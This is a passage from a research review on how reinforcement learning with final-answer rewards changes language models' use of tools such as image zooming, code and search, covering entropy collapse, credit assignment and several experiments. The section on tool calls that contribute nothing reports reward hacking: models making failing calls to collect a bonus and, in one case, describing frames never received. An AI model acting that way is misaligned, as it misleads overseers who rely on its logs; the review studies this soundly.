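A language model's behaviours share parameters, so practice with direct answers could also improve the checkable method, which the two-method model leaves out. Suppose each direct attempt counted as a tenth of a use of the checkable method. With r = 0.1, the methods would draw level after about 2,000 attempts instead of 22,000, and p would be about 0.05 at that point instead of 0.0066. The gap would keep closing however rare the checkable method became.

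Interference would have the opposite effect. Suppose each direct attempt undid a tenth of the practice gained from one use of the checkable method, much as unused skills faded in Hotaling and colleagues' third experiment. The checkable method would then improve only while the policy used it in more than 9% of attempts. With r = 0.05 or 0.1, its share would fall below 9% before it caught up with the direct method. It would then keep getting worse and rarer, so even the smooth model would contain a permanent trap. With r = 0.02, it would still catch up.

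Mathematical results exist only for much simpler forms of parameter sharing. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that softmax policy gradient converges to the best option when the options share parameters through a fixed list of features and those features meet certain conditions. The proof again assumes fixed rewards.

### Whether training narrows what language models try

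If updates make less common behaviours rarer, a trained model should produce a narrower range of answers than the model it started from. Researchers often measure this range with *entropy*, which is high when probability is spread over many choices and low when it is concentrated on a few. A policy split evenly between two methods has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to about 0.06 bits when the probability of one method drops to p = 0.0066.

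*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes *entropy collapse*, in which a language model's entropy falls to a very low level during training. It finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause. *ENVS* (2026) summarises an explanation by Cui and colleagues that entropy falls when training tends to favour choices the model already makes often. They found this throughout training with four algorithms, including GRPO. *ENVS* also found that, in 54 situations, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to operate software through its screen spread its choices over fewer actions than the policy it started from.

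Part of the collapse depends on settings that developers can change. Algorithms such as GRPO usually *clip* updates, which limits how far each update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing the limit on increases raised entropy, while removing the limit on decreases lowered it.

Low entropy doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, one algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model it trained solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems. Entropy is also an average over many choices, most of which have nothing to do with whether a model uses a tool or shows its working.

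#### One attempt or hundreds

A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. *Pass@k* is the share of problems solved within k attempts. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training cuts that 1% to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2.5%. Pass@256 is therefore sensitive to rare successes that hardly affect the average score.

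*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

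Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of its 25.

Lower entropy doesn't fully explain the narrowing either. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's output more random until its entropy matched that of the starting model. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling 32 rollouts per question during training instead of eight also helped a little but didn't close the gap.

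They conclude that current reinforcement learning mostly makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Plyusov and colleagues consider the question open, citing two groups that found that longer or more carefully scaled training can let models solve new problems. Their own experiments show that the answer depends on how training is set up. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different group sizes and gave it one or 256 attempts at each test problem.

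| Model | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, 256 attempts | Other tasks, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| Groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| Groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |

Training with groups of two improved both scores on mathematics, so training doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve. Groups of eight did the most damage, which fits the formula for groups that miss rare correct solutions, though the formula can't predict exactly which group size will be worst. On the other tasks, every trained model, including those Plyusov and colleagues trained with other algorithms, did worse than the untrained model when both had 256 attempts. The sweep covered only one model, so the best group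 size may well differ for others.

A fall in pass@k doesn't always mean that a model has lost alternative methods. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models to solve mazes, counting only one sequence of moves as correct for each maze. Pass@k still dropped in some runs, although there was no second solution to lose. A model could also stop zooming altogether and keep its pass@256 if it found the same answers by looking at the whole image.

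Another of their measurements comes closer to the two-method model. They collected correct mathematical solutions that Qwen2.5-7B had rarely produced before training, and checked how much less likely training had made them. Their probability fell least with groups of two and most with groups of eight, with groups of 32 in between. The solutions were chosen for being correct and rare, so they were not necessarily easier for people to check.

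## How final-answer rewards can penalise tool calls

In the two-method model, the checkable method became rarer either because it earned less reward at first or by chance. A tool call can also work properly and still become less likely because the model makes a mistake later. If a model's Python program correctly computes 3/7 but the model then answers 7/3, GRPO penalises the program's tokens along with the rest of the response.

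Training may penalise zooming because the model gets more answers right by answering directly, but it may also misplace the blame and penalise zooming when the model would do worse without it. A developer could tell the two cases apart by stopping rollouts just before the call and letting the model continue many times with it and many times without it.

Final-answer rewards often seem to penalise useful tool calls. In *TAPO*, Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images with a zoom tool and two kinds of search. At a moderate similarity threshold, more than half of the calls in failed rollouts matched a call in a successful rollout on the same question. A match doesn't prove that the call was useful, because the successful rollout might have reached the right answer without it.

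But penalising some good calls doesn't necessarily make the policy use a helpful tool less. Suppose a tool raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and half of the rollouts use it. Training penalises the calls in the 40% of tool rollouts that fail, but rollouts with the tool still have an average advantage of +0.2 and those without it −0.2, so the policy learns to use the tool more. The misplaced blame mostly adds noise, which gets worse in long rollouts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a rollout of 100 turns than in single-turn reasoning.

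### When the penalties outweigh the rewards

A further problem, identified in *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, is that the penalties on tool calls can outweigh the rewards even when most answers are right. The paper studies rollouts made up of several *turns*, which are stretches of model output that each end in a tool call or an answer. The version of GRPO it analyses copies a rollout's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean and standard deviation, so a rollout with four turns counts twice as much towards the baseline as one with two.

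The advantages then add up to zero over all the turns in a group, but not necessarily over the *tool tokens*, the tokens that make up tool calls. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, and the reward depends only on the answer, then

total advantage on tool tokens = √(M₊ × M₋) × (tool tokens per turn in right rollouts − tool tokens per turn in wrong rollouts)

Here M₊ and M₋ are the numbers of turns in right and wrong rollouts. The square root is positive, so the total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than right ones.

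In a hypothetical group of eight rollouts, five are correct and use two turns and 40 tool tokens each. The other three are wrong and use four turns and 120 tool tokens each.

| | Right rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in total | 10 | 12 |
| Tool tokens in total | 200 | 360 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 20 | 30 |
| Advantage of each token | +1.095 | −0.913 |
| Total advantage on tool tokens | +219.1 | −328.6 |

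The total is −109.5, although most of the answers are right. If the baseline counted each rollout once, as in ordinary GRPO, the sign would depend on tool tokens per rollout instead, and the total would be about −310.

A negative total doesn't necessarily make tool calls rarer, because the total depends on the baseline, and shifting the baseline by a fixed amount doesn't change the average update over many samples. On average, a call loses probability only if it leads to worse results than the alternatives the model might have written at that point. But real training uses limited samples, and Chung and colleagues' experiments showed that the baseline can then affect what a learner ends up doing. If most tool tokens have negative advantages, a typical update shifts probability away from the calls the model has just written and towards calls it didn't write. Most alternatives to a working call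 probably don't work, so this could make calls less reliable without making them less common, though the paper doesn't test this inference separately.

### Long failures and retries

Many training programs average the update over all the tokens in a batch, which gives long rollouts more influence. Suppose the right rollouts in the example are 200 tokens long and the wrong ones 1,000. The three wrong rollouts out of eight then contain three quarters of the tokens. Averaging over tokens gives a tool credit of −0.027 per token. Giving each rollout equal weight would make it +0.096, because tool tokens make up 20% of each right rollout and only 12% of each wrong one.

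*When Credit Turns Against Tools* made this comparison for 500 batches from a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Averaging over tokens instead of rollouts turned the credit from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches, and from negative to positive in 1%. The paper didn't train a second model with rollouts weighted equally, so we don't know whether that would have helped. Equal weighting also has a drawback: longer wrong rollouts receive a smaller penalty per token.

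Rollouts that end in a wrong answer are often long because the model retries after an error. At the end of the training run, the model called a tool again on the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. It wrote a median of 2,048 further tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. Retrying is usually sensible, but if the final answer is wrong, the retry gets the same negative advantage as the failed call, even if the retry worked.

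All four models the paper examined retried more often in wrong rollouts than in right ones. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 60.6% and 36.0%. Hard questions may explain part of this difference, since they could cause both more errors and more wrong answers.

### Worse calls rather than fewer

In this run, the model's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a comparison model without tools. During the decline, the model kept calling tools about as often as before, but more of the calls failed.

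| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with at least one tool call | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that executed successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per right rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |

This is more a decline in the quality of tool calls than an abandonment of them. Most rollouts would still contain tool calls, but about half of those calls would have failed, leaving someone reading the logs with less to check.

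Retries could explain some of the fall in the success rate, because a model stuck on one question adds several failed calls to the count. They probably don't explain all of it, since only 49% of first calls succeeded in the evaluation at step 500. That evaluation, however, used different problems from training.

The timing also complicates the explanation. Wrong rollouts already contained more tool tokens per turn than correct ones in 173 of the first 200 batches, before accuracy began to fall. The average gap then grew from about 24 tokens per turn to 122. Accuracy can therefore improve despite a small gap, and the decline could have partly caused the gap to grow, because a model whose calls fail more often writes more retries.

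Rewards for final answers can also reinforce bad calls. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a rollout that earned full reward even though the parser had rejected 90 of its tool calls over 144 turns. Its developers restarted training from an earlier checkpoint with a penalty of 0.1 for each format error. After training collapsed twice more, they had shortened the rollouts and begun ending any rollout with zero reward at its first malformed call.

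Final-answer rewards do not always harm tool use. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model was given supervised training with tools before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its working tool calls rose from fewer than one per rollout to about one, and its accuracy on number puzzles improved.

### A correction in three parts

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes a method called Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, or TACA, which makes three changes to training.

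When the average advantage on a group's tool tokens is negative, *Advantage Projection* adds the same amount to every tool token's advantage to bring the average to zero. In the group of eight, it would add 0.196, raising the advantage of tool tokens in right rollouts from +1.095 to +1.291 and in wrong rollouts from −0.913 to −0.717. Calls that led to wrong answers would still be penalised, and the difference between the two kinds of rollout would stay the same.

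*Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered the same question directly. If the rollouts that used a tool earned more on average, it raises the advantage of the tokens that open a tool call and lowers that of the tokens that open a direct answer. If they earned less, it does the reverse. The adjustment is smaller when either kind of rollout is rare.

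*Supervised Replay* saves tool calls from rollouts that ended in a correct answer and trains the model to reproduce them. The model therefore still gets practice at writing working calls even if its recent rollouts contain few of them.

TACA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.63% with multi-turn GRPO to 33.24%, a gain of 4.61 percentage points. The gains were 3.61 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 3.38 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.56 for a small Llama model. Removing any one of TACA's three parts lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points. TACA also raised the success rate on a simulated shopping task from 56.8% to 67.2%.

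The experiments test no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they use one training seed, so they don't show how much the gains vary between runs. The evidence that TACA keeps tool calls working is also weaker than the accuracy results. Over the first 100 training steps, 86.3% of TACA's calls executed, compared with 79.5% for another training method, ReTool, which almost never called a tool in that run. But the decline in the earlier run, which used a different model, began only after step 200.

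TACA is also not designed to protect a behaviour that earns less reward at first. In the invented group from the first section, both rollouts that zoomed were wrong, while three of the six text rollouts were right. Decision Contrast would therefore push the model further away from zooming. That is reasonable if zooming will always earn less, but if the model only needed more practice, it would stop zooming sooner. Supervised Replay might offset this, although there would be few correct zooms for the model to copy.

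### Confused control tokens

A different explanation for failing tool calls involves *control tokens*, the special markers that the surrounding program uses to detect where a call begins or where the model's turn ends. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 tasks that required several tool calls. A rollout earned a reward only if the whole interaction was correct.

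In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training made certain control tokens far too likely. At first, stray control tokens appeared in ordinary sentences. Later, most outputs were little more than a token that opened a tool call, followed immediately by one that ended the turn. The model's score on the training benchmark fell from 3.5% to zero.

Hao and colleagues then tested the collapsed model on another benchmark, ACEBench, with two formats for tool calls. It scored 0 in the format it had trained with, down from 31.6 before training, and 24.75 in ACEBench's own format, down from 26.00. The model could evidently still choose and fill in tool calls when it didn't have to use the format from training.

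This test supports only the conclusion that the model kept its ability to use tools on simpler tasks, an ability it already had before reinforcement learning. The test doesn't show that multi-step tool use survived, because in ACEBench's own format the model scored zero on multi-turn tasks both before and after training.

In other runs, too, models failed to use abilities they had. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that scores on tasks requiring two tool calls at once fell from 69.5 or more to 0.5 or less after reinforcement learning. In 95 of 96 cases the developers examined, the model made the missing call on its next turn. It had learned to make one call at a time because its training environment always returned a result after each call. Meanwhile, its score on a set of multi-turn tasks rose from 34 to 58.

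*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a more damaging case in a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Over 29 training steps, its rollouts shrank from about 19 turns to one. In a typical late rollout, the model wrote its intended commands in its prose and never called the tool to run them. A reader could still see what the model intended to do but had no results to check.

Hao and colleagues' most effective fix was to alternate reinforcement learning with supervised training. When every rollout on a question failed, they trained the model on a correct solution, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final score to 20.0%. Adding a stronger model's written analyses of the rollouts raised it to 25.75%. The other model, Qwen3-1.7B, did better with correct solutions alone, which raised its score from 12.5% to 23.25%.

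These fixes made the smaller model more dependent on one format. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 8.75 after training with correct solutions and 12.00 when the written analyses were added, both less than half its score before training. Supervised training before reinforcement learning was less reliable. It helped the smaller model, but Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the two stages using different markers around Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning.

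### Telling the explanations apart

Negative credit and confused control tokens could both affect the same run, and one might cause the other, but they lead to different predictions. If negative credit is the main problem, updates should tend to lower the probability of the calls the model writes, including their opening markers. In the collapse Hao and colleagues reported, the opening marker became more likely, but in the wrong places. Tracking that marker's probability both where a call belongs and where it doesn't would help to distinguish the two explanations.

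Changing the tool-call format would be another test. If the 3-billion-parameter model's calls worked again in a new format, that would point to damaged markers. If its programs still crashed, the problem would lie in the code. Sorting failed calls into malformed requests and code errors would give similar evidence without new training.

A more direct test would apply Advantage Projection alone to Hao and colleagues' training set-up, so that the average credit on tool tokens could not be negative. If the model still collapsed, negative credit would not be necessary for the collapse. If the collapse disappeared across several seeds, negative credit and the collapse would probably be connected.

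### Giving each turn its own credit

Many researchers have tried to replace the single score for a rollout with separate credit for each turn. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) notes that these methods often need something extra, such as a learned estimate of progress, an outside judge or repeated visits to the same situation.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of extra rewards from the effect of assigning them to the right turn. The model had to search Wikipedia once before answering a question.

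| Training reward | Tool-execution score, out of 0.2 | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 0 | 0% |
| Final output and search, combined into one score | 0.2 | 33.5% |
| Final output and search, with separate credit for each turn | 0.2 | 50.1% |

Rewarding successful searches was enough to keep the model searching successfully, even when that reward was included in a single score for the whole rollout. Crediting each turn separately then brought a large further gain in correct answers. But this method has to sample a new group of continuations at every turn before the last. With groups of eight and six turns, that would take 8⁵, or 32,768, rollouts for one question.

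Local rewards can also steer training away from correct final answers. Wei and colleagues split each rollout into single turns and trained on them separately with PPO, which trains a second model to predict the baseline. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 29.3%, compared with 44.7% when they rewarded each turn but kept the rollouts whole. The split version often earned high rewards for intermediate steps but got the final answer wrong.

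Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid both extra rollouts and a judge by measuring whether a tool's result makes the right answer easier to predict. A frozen copy of the starting model gives the log-probability of the right answer before and after each call. If d is the distance of that log-probability from zero, the basic credit for a call is

ln(d before the call / d after the call)

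A search that reduces d from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. A useful search can therefore earn positive credit of its own in a rollout that fails, although training still combines this credit with the final-answer score. The idea resembles Peng and colleagues' test of whether a model's crops were informative, so it might favour calls that give a checker real evidence. This scoring works only when developers know the right answer.

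With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult search benchmark rose from 7.2 to 35.6, and a 30-billion-parameter model's rose from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured from the models' scores before training, so they include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved.

When a tool call in a failed rollout closely matches one in a successful rollout, Dong and colleagues' method reduces the call's penalty but never turns it into a reward. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven search benchmarks from 56.3% to 59.6%. Under ordinary GRPO, the number of tool calls per rollout fell steadily during training, and the method largely reversed this decline. Allowing calls in failed rollouts to earn positive credit made training less stable.

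Other methods test a call by restarting from the same point. *RTPO* (2026) samples several continuations from one turn and compares their outcomes. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) saves effort by having a judge pick a part of the rollout that may have mattered. It then runs new continuations from the start and end of that part, and adds credit only if the model succeeds more often from the end than from the start.

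These methods reduce misplaced blame, but they still measure a call's value to the current model. As *RTPO* points out, even a strong action can end in zero reward if the model makes mistakes afterwards. Suppose a model zooms in on the right sign but can't yet read enlarged crops reliably. New continuations from that point would often fail, so the zoom would earn little credit. That would accurately reflect the zoom's value today, but not what it could be worth once the model had learned to read the crop.

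## Whether models stop using tools during training

The clearest case of a model that stopped using its tools comes from Su and colleagues' work on zooming. They trained the same model with and without an extra reward for using its tools, and recorded how often it used them during training.

### The Pixel Reasoner experiment

Su and colleagues first gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a *warm start* with its cropping and frame-selection tools. A warm start is supervised training on demonstrations of a behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. Of the 7,500 demonstrations, 5,500 used a tool and 2,000 used only text.

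Each tool demonstration followed a template: describe the whole picture, zoom in on the relevant part, describe that part, then answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions. When Su and colleagues let it write whole demonstrations, it sometimes cropped the image incorrectly but still gave the right answer. Copying such examples could have taught the smaller model to ignore its crops.

They also put deliberate mistakes, such as a crop of the wrong region, into 70% of the image demonstrations and followed each with a correct crop. They excluded the mistaken calls from the training signal so that the model could learn to recover from such mistakes without learning to make them.

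Reinforcement learning then used 15,000 questions. When only right answers earned reward, the share of rollouts that used a tool fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. Su and colleagues call this a "learning trap". They say the model still used the tools poorly, so rollouts with tools failed more often than text-only rollouts. They also say many training questions didn't need a closer look, so the model could earn reward without the tools.

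A bonus for using the tools changed the outcome. Tool use fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 more, and then climbed to roughly 80%. The table compares this run with versions that left out part of the setup. The last column is the average score on V* Bench and three other benchmarks, which test counting objects, understanding videos and reading infographics.

| Version | Tool use during reinforcement learning | V* Bench | Average of four |
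|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no tools | No reinforcement learning | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Demonstrations only | No reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 70.1 |
| Demonstrations, no bonus | Fell from 55% to 0 | 81.1 | 75.0 |
| Bonus, no demonstrations | Fell from 20% to 0 | 81.7 | 75.2 |
| Bonus, demonstrations without mistakes | Rose, but calls failed more and more often | 80.1 | 72.9 |
| Bonus and full demonstrations | Dipped, levelled off, rose to about 80% | 84.3 | 77.5 |

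The bonus added 3.2 points on V* Bench and about 2.5 on average. The V* Bench gain is only about six of its 191 questions, but the bonus also raised scores on the other three benchmarks. Most of the improvement over the original model didn't depend on using tools at the end of training. The two versions that stopped using them still gained more than four points on average, compared with 6.6 for the full method.

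The warm start on demonstrations alone lowered the model's scores on three of the four benchmarks but raised its score on V* Bench. Reinforcement learning then more than made up for the lower scores.

### How a small bonus kept the tools in use

The bonus went only to rollouts that used a tool, and it shrank as tool use on the same question became more common:

bonus = 0.5 × max(0.3 − share of the question's rollouts that used a tool, 0)

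In a group of eight, a rollout that used a tool would get a bonus of 0.0875 if it were the only one to do so, 0.025 if two did, and nothing if three or more did. A separate penalty took away 0.05 for every tool call after a rollout's first.

These amounts are small compared with the reward of 1 for a right answer. Suppose three of the seven text rollouts in a group are right and the only rollout that zooms is wrong. The group's mean reward is about 0.39, so the rollout that zooms still has a negative advantage, and the bonus hardly changes it.

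The bonus matters much more when all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, because the group would otherwise give no learning signal. With the bonus, the only answer that zooms in has the highest reward in the group. GRPO divides that answer's small difference from the group's mean by a correspondingly small standard deviation, so its advantage is +2.65, and would be the same if the bonus were a hundred times smaller. A right answer gets only +1 when half the answers are right. By this arithmetic, much of the bonus's effect came from questions that would otherwise not have changed the model, though Su and colleagues don't measure its effect there separately.

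The bonus apparently wasn't enough without demonstrations. Su and colleagues describe that run as their full method without the warm start, which implies that it kept the bonus, yet tool use still fell to zero. When tool use was at its starting rate of 20%, the bonus would have averaged about 0.03 per rollout with a tool, while text-only rollouts were 26 percentage points more accurate.

The bonus also cannot directly explain the later rise to 80%, because it stops once 30% of a question's rollouts use a tool. Something else must have favoured tool use by then, most likely that it led to more right answers. The rise is the experiment's best evidence that zooming was an initially costly behaviour that had begun to increase reward.

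### Was it a learning trap?

The four-part test for a learning trap is stricter than Su and colleagues' use of the term. Under the test, the behaviour must also come to outperform the alternative with practice and make the finished model better.

Ordinary training clearly reduced tool use. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw the same result in *VerlTool*, where they trained the same starting model with their own software. Without a reward for tool use, the model's tool calls fell to zero within a few training steps, and it scored 78.8% on V* Bench, compared with 82.7% with the reward. The two teams share several members, so the replication is only partly independent.

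Tools also seem to have worked less well than text at first. They did badly before the warm start, and Su and colleagues report that rollouts with tools still earned less reward than text-only rollouts during the long plateau. This comparison is also rough, because the model chose when to use tools.

It is less clear whether zooming became more accurate than text. Su and colleagues say the gap in accuracy between the two narrowed, which doesn't establish that zooming overtook text. The later rise in zooming suggests that it did on many questions, but to confirm this, they would have had to make the trained model answer the same questions with zooming and with text.

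The finished model was better, but the experiment doesn't show that better zooming was the reason. The bonus also produced updates from groups that would otherwise have had none, and those extra updates may have improved the model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the finished model's crops with random ones, its accuracy on V* fell by only about two points. Testing the same model with its tools switched off would help separate these explanations, as would a run that rewarded some other harmless habit on the same schedule.

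Other causes of lost tool use seem less likely here. Negative credit on tool tokens may have contributed, but the model in the run that *When Credit Turns Against Tools* analysed kept calling its tools, and the calls got worse. In the runs where Hao and colleagues found damaged control tokens, accuracy collapsed, whereas this model's accuracy improved as it gave up its tools.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can eliminate tool use, but weaker evidence that the model would have learned to benefit from the tools.

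### Tool calls that contribute nothing

One version had the bonus but learned only from demonstrations without mistakes. Its tool use rose at first, and so did the share of calls that failed. Su and colleagues found rollouts in which a call returned an error message and the model still answered correctly. They call this *reward hacking*, earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The model got the bonus for any call, even one that failed, so it could collect the bonus and then answer from its first look at the picture.

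This version scored 72.9 on average, about two points below the one that had stopped using tools. Preserving tool use had therefore made the model worse and produced useless records.

Such a record can mislead someone who checks the model's work. Suppose a log lists a call to zoom in on a street sign, followed by a correct report of the sign's text. A reader would naturally assume that the model read the sign in the crop, even if the call had failed and the answer came from somewhere else. In that case, the correct answer is weak evidence that the model can read small signs. A person who read the tool's output in the log would notice the error, but someone who only counted tool calls, or saw a summary listing each call beside the final answer, would think the model was checking its work more and more often.

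How the model responds to an error also matters. In one failed rollout that Su and colleagues print, the model acknowledges a problem with selecting frames and says that it will describe the scene instead, so a reader can tell that the answer isn't based on the requested frames. The rollout in which the model described frames it had never received is more misleading than one with no tool call, because without a call the reader would at least know that there was nothing to check.

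### When dropping a tool costs little

A model may also stop zooming because zooming doesn't help much. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained Mini-o3 on questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing. Demonstrations and reinforcement learning had already taught Mini-o3 to zoom, so lack of practice is a less likely reason for it to stop than it was for Pixel Reasoner.

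Training used 1,200 questions. The main test was 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions. A second benchmark, CV-Bench-3D, tested depth and distance more generally.

| Training | Rollouts with a tool at the end | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | About 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| The same, with tools banned | 0% | 58.1% | Not reported |
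| Bonus for right answers that used a tool | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Extra pressure to keep outputs varied | 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Extra pressure, with tools banned | 0% | 57.8% | Not reported |

Ordinary training nearly eliminated zooming within 80 steps while accuracy rose. Making the model zoom every time added only 0.7 points on 3DSRBench and lowered its score on CV-Bench-3D. Kim and colleagues also tried Su and colleagues' bonus and found the same pattern. Continued zooming therefore didn't reveal a large benefit that ordinary training had missed, and the drop in zooming was largely justified in terms of the training objective.

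Long rollouts don't explain the drop in zooming by themselves. Zooming makes rollouts longer, and some training methods treat a rollout that hits its limit as a failure, but Kim and colleagues left such rollouts out of the advantage calculation. They also saw a similar drop with a different set of 6,000 training questions. The drop may also come from policy gradient's tendency to favour the more common of two equally good methods, though they didn't test this. That tendency would matter here because zooming began at about 20% of rollouts and was worth roughly as much as answering directly.

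Zooming seems to have been useful during training. The model that began with tools and gave them up finished 1.1 points ahead of the one that never had them. Kim and colleagues compare the tools to scaffolding, which is removed once a building is finished. The gap is small, but the runs with varied outputs give better support. These runs added a term that raised the policy's entropy whenever it fell below a target, which helped only when the model could zoom. The model reached 62.9% with zooming and 57.8% without it. Both figures are the best scores at any point in training, so they can be compared with each other but not strictly with the other rows.

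These results are mixed for someone who wants records to check. Keeping the tool in every rollout did not lower the score on the main benchmark, but the extra crops mostly showed the same places. At an early point in training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one without it, and crops of the same picture overlapped just as much in both. The pressure for varied outputs spread the crops out more, but the model then stopped making them.

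Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with medical images and a broader set of tools, including tools for reading text and detecting objects. Ordinary training reduced tool use and reached 46.3% accuracy. A tool-use bonus made the model use tools almost always and raised accuracy to 47.2%. Encouraging varied outputs instead raised it to 48.8%, even though tool use declined.

#### Database queries

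Jiang and colleagues trained a model to turn questions into SQL, the language used for querying databases. The model could execute test queries and see the results before giving its final query. After several dozen training steps, it ran far fewer test queries. The finished model still matched a specialised system on Spider, a standard benchmark for this task, with 83.9% of its queries correct.

Jiang and colleagues think the model had learned what simple queries would return and no longer needed to run them, but they don't report an experiment that tests this. The drop in tool use does little harm to oversight, because although people lose the intermediate results, the final answer is a query that anyone can run to check the work.

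Hou and colleagues' models are a more worrying case. They stopped using code to manipulate images, and their final answer was a short text, so a checker had much less to examine.

### When tool use survives or grows

By contrast, tool use rose sharply when Jiang and colleagues, in the same set of experiments, trained Qwen3-8B to answer difficult questions by searching the web. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require looking things up, the trained model scored up to 34.0%, compared with 20.4% for the original model without tools. A model can't easily memorise everything that a search might return, so answering without searching was a poor alternative from the start.

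Tool use also grew in the number puzzles in *Learning to Use Tools*, from below one call per rollout to about one. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and could check its arithmetic with a calculator, but it earned reward only for its final answer.

The model with the calculator was already ahead when reinforcement learning began, so the tool had no early disadvantage to overcome. After demonstrations alone, that model solved 35.8% of the puzzles at the first attempt, compared with 26.4% for a model trained without the calculator. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the figures were 56.6% and 50.6%.

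Many of the calculator calls may also only confirm what the model has already worked out. The demonstrations included such calls, and in one printed solution the model reaches 44 in its written working before sending the whole expression to the calculator. These calls still help a checker, because the calculator returns the correct value however the model found the expression.

Tool use grew with RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On the same task with GRPO, which does, both tool use and reward collapsed after about 30 steps. Because reward fell too, the model hadn't simply switched to a better method that didn't use tools. *Learning to Use Tools* attributes the collapse to dividing by the standard deviation and to not discarding groups in which every rollout scores the same. The GRPO run also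 sampled less varied rollouts and had a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

#### Less harm rather than more help

The strongest evidence that models don't inevitably abandon zooming during training comes from *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* It followed two models through 1,600 training steps that rewarded only correct answers. Qwen3-VL-8B had already been trained with the crop tool used to zoom, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not. At regular intervals, the researchers tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

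| | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Chance that a call fixes an answer the model would get wrong without the tool | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Chance that a call spoils an answer the model would get right without the tool | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

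Access to the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 6.4 points before training and raised it by 2.0 points afterwards. The model kept making some useful tool calls even though it received no bonus or demonstrations. In Su and colleagues' experiment, the same starting model stopped using its tools.

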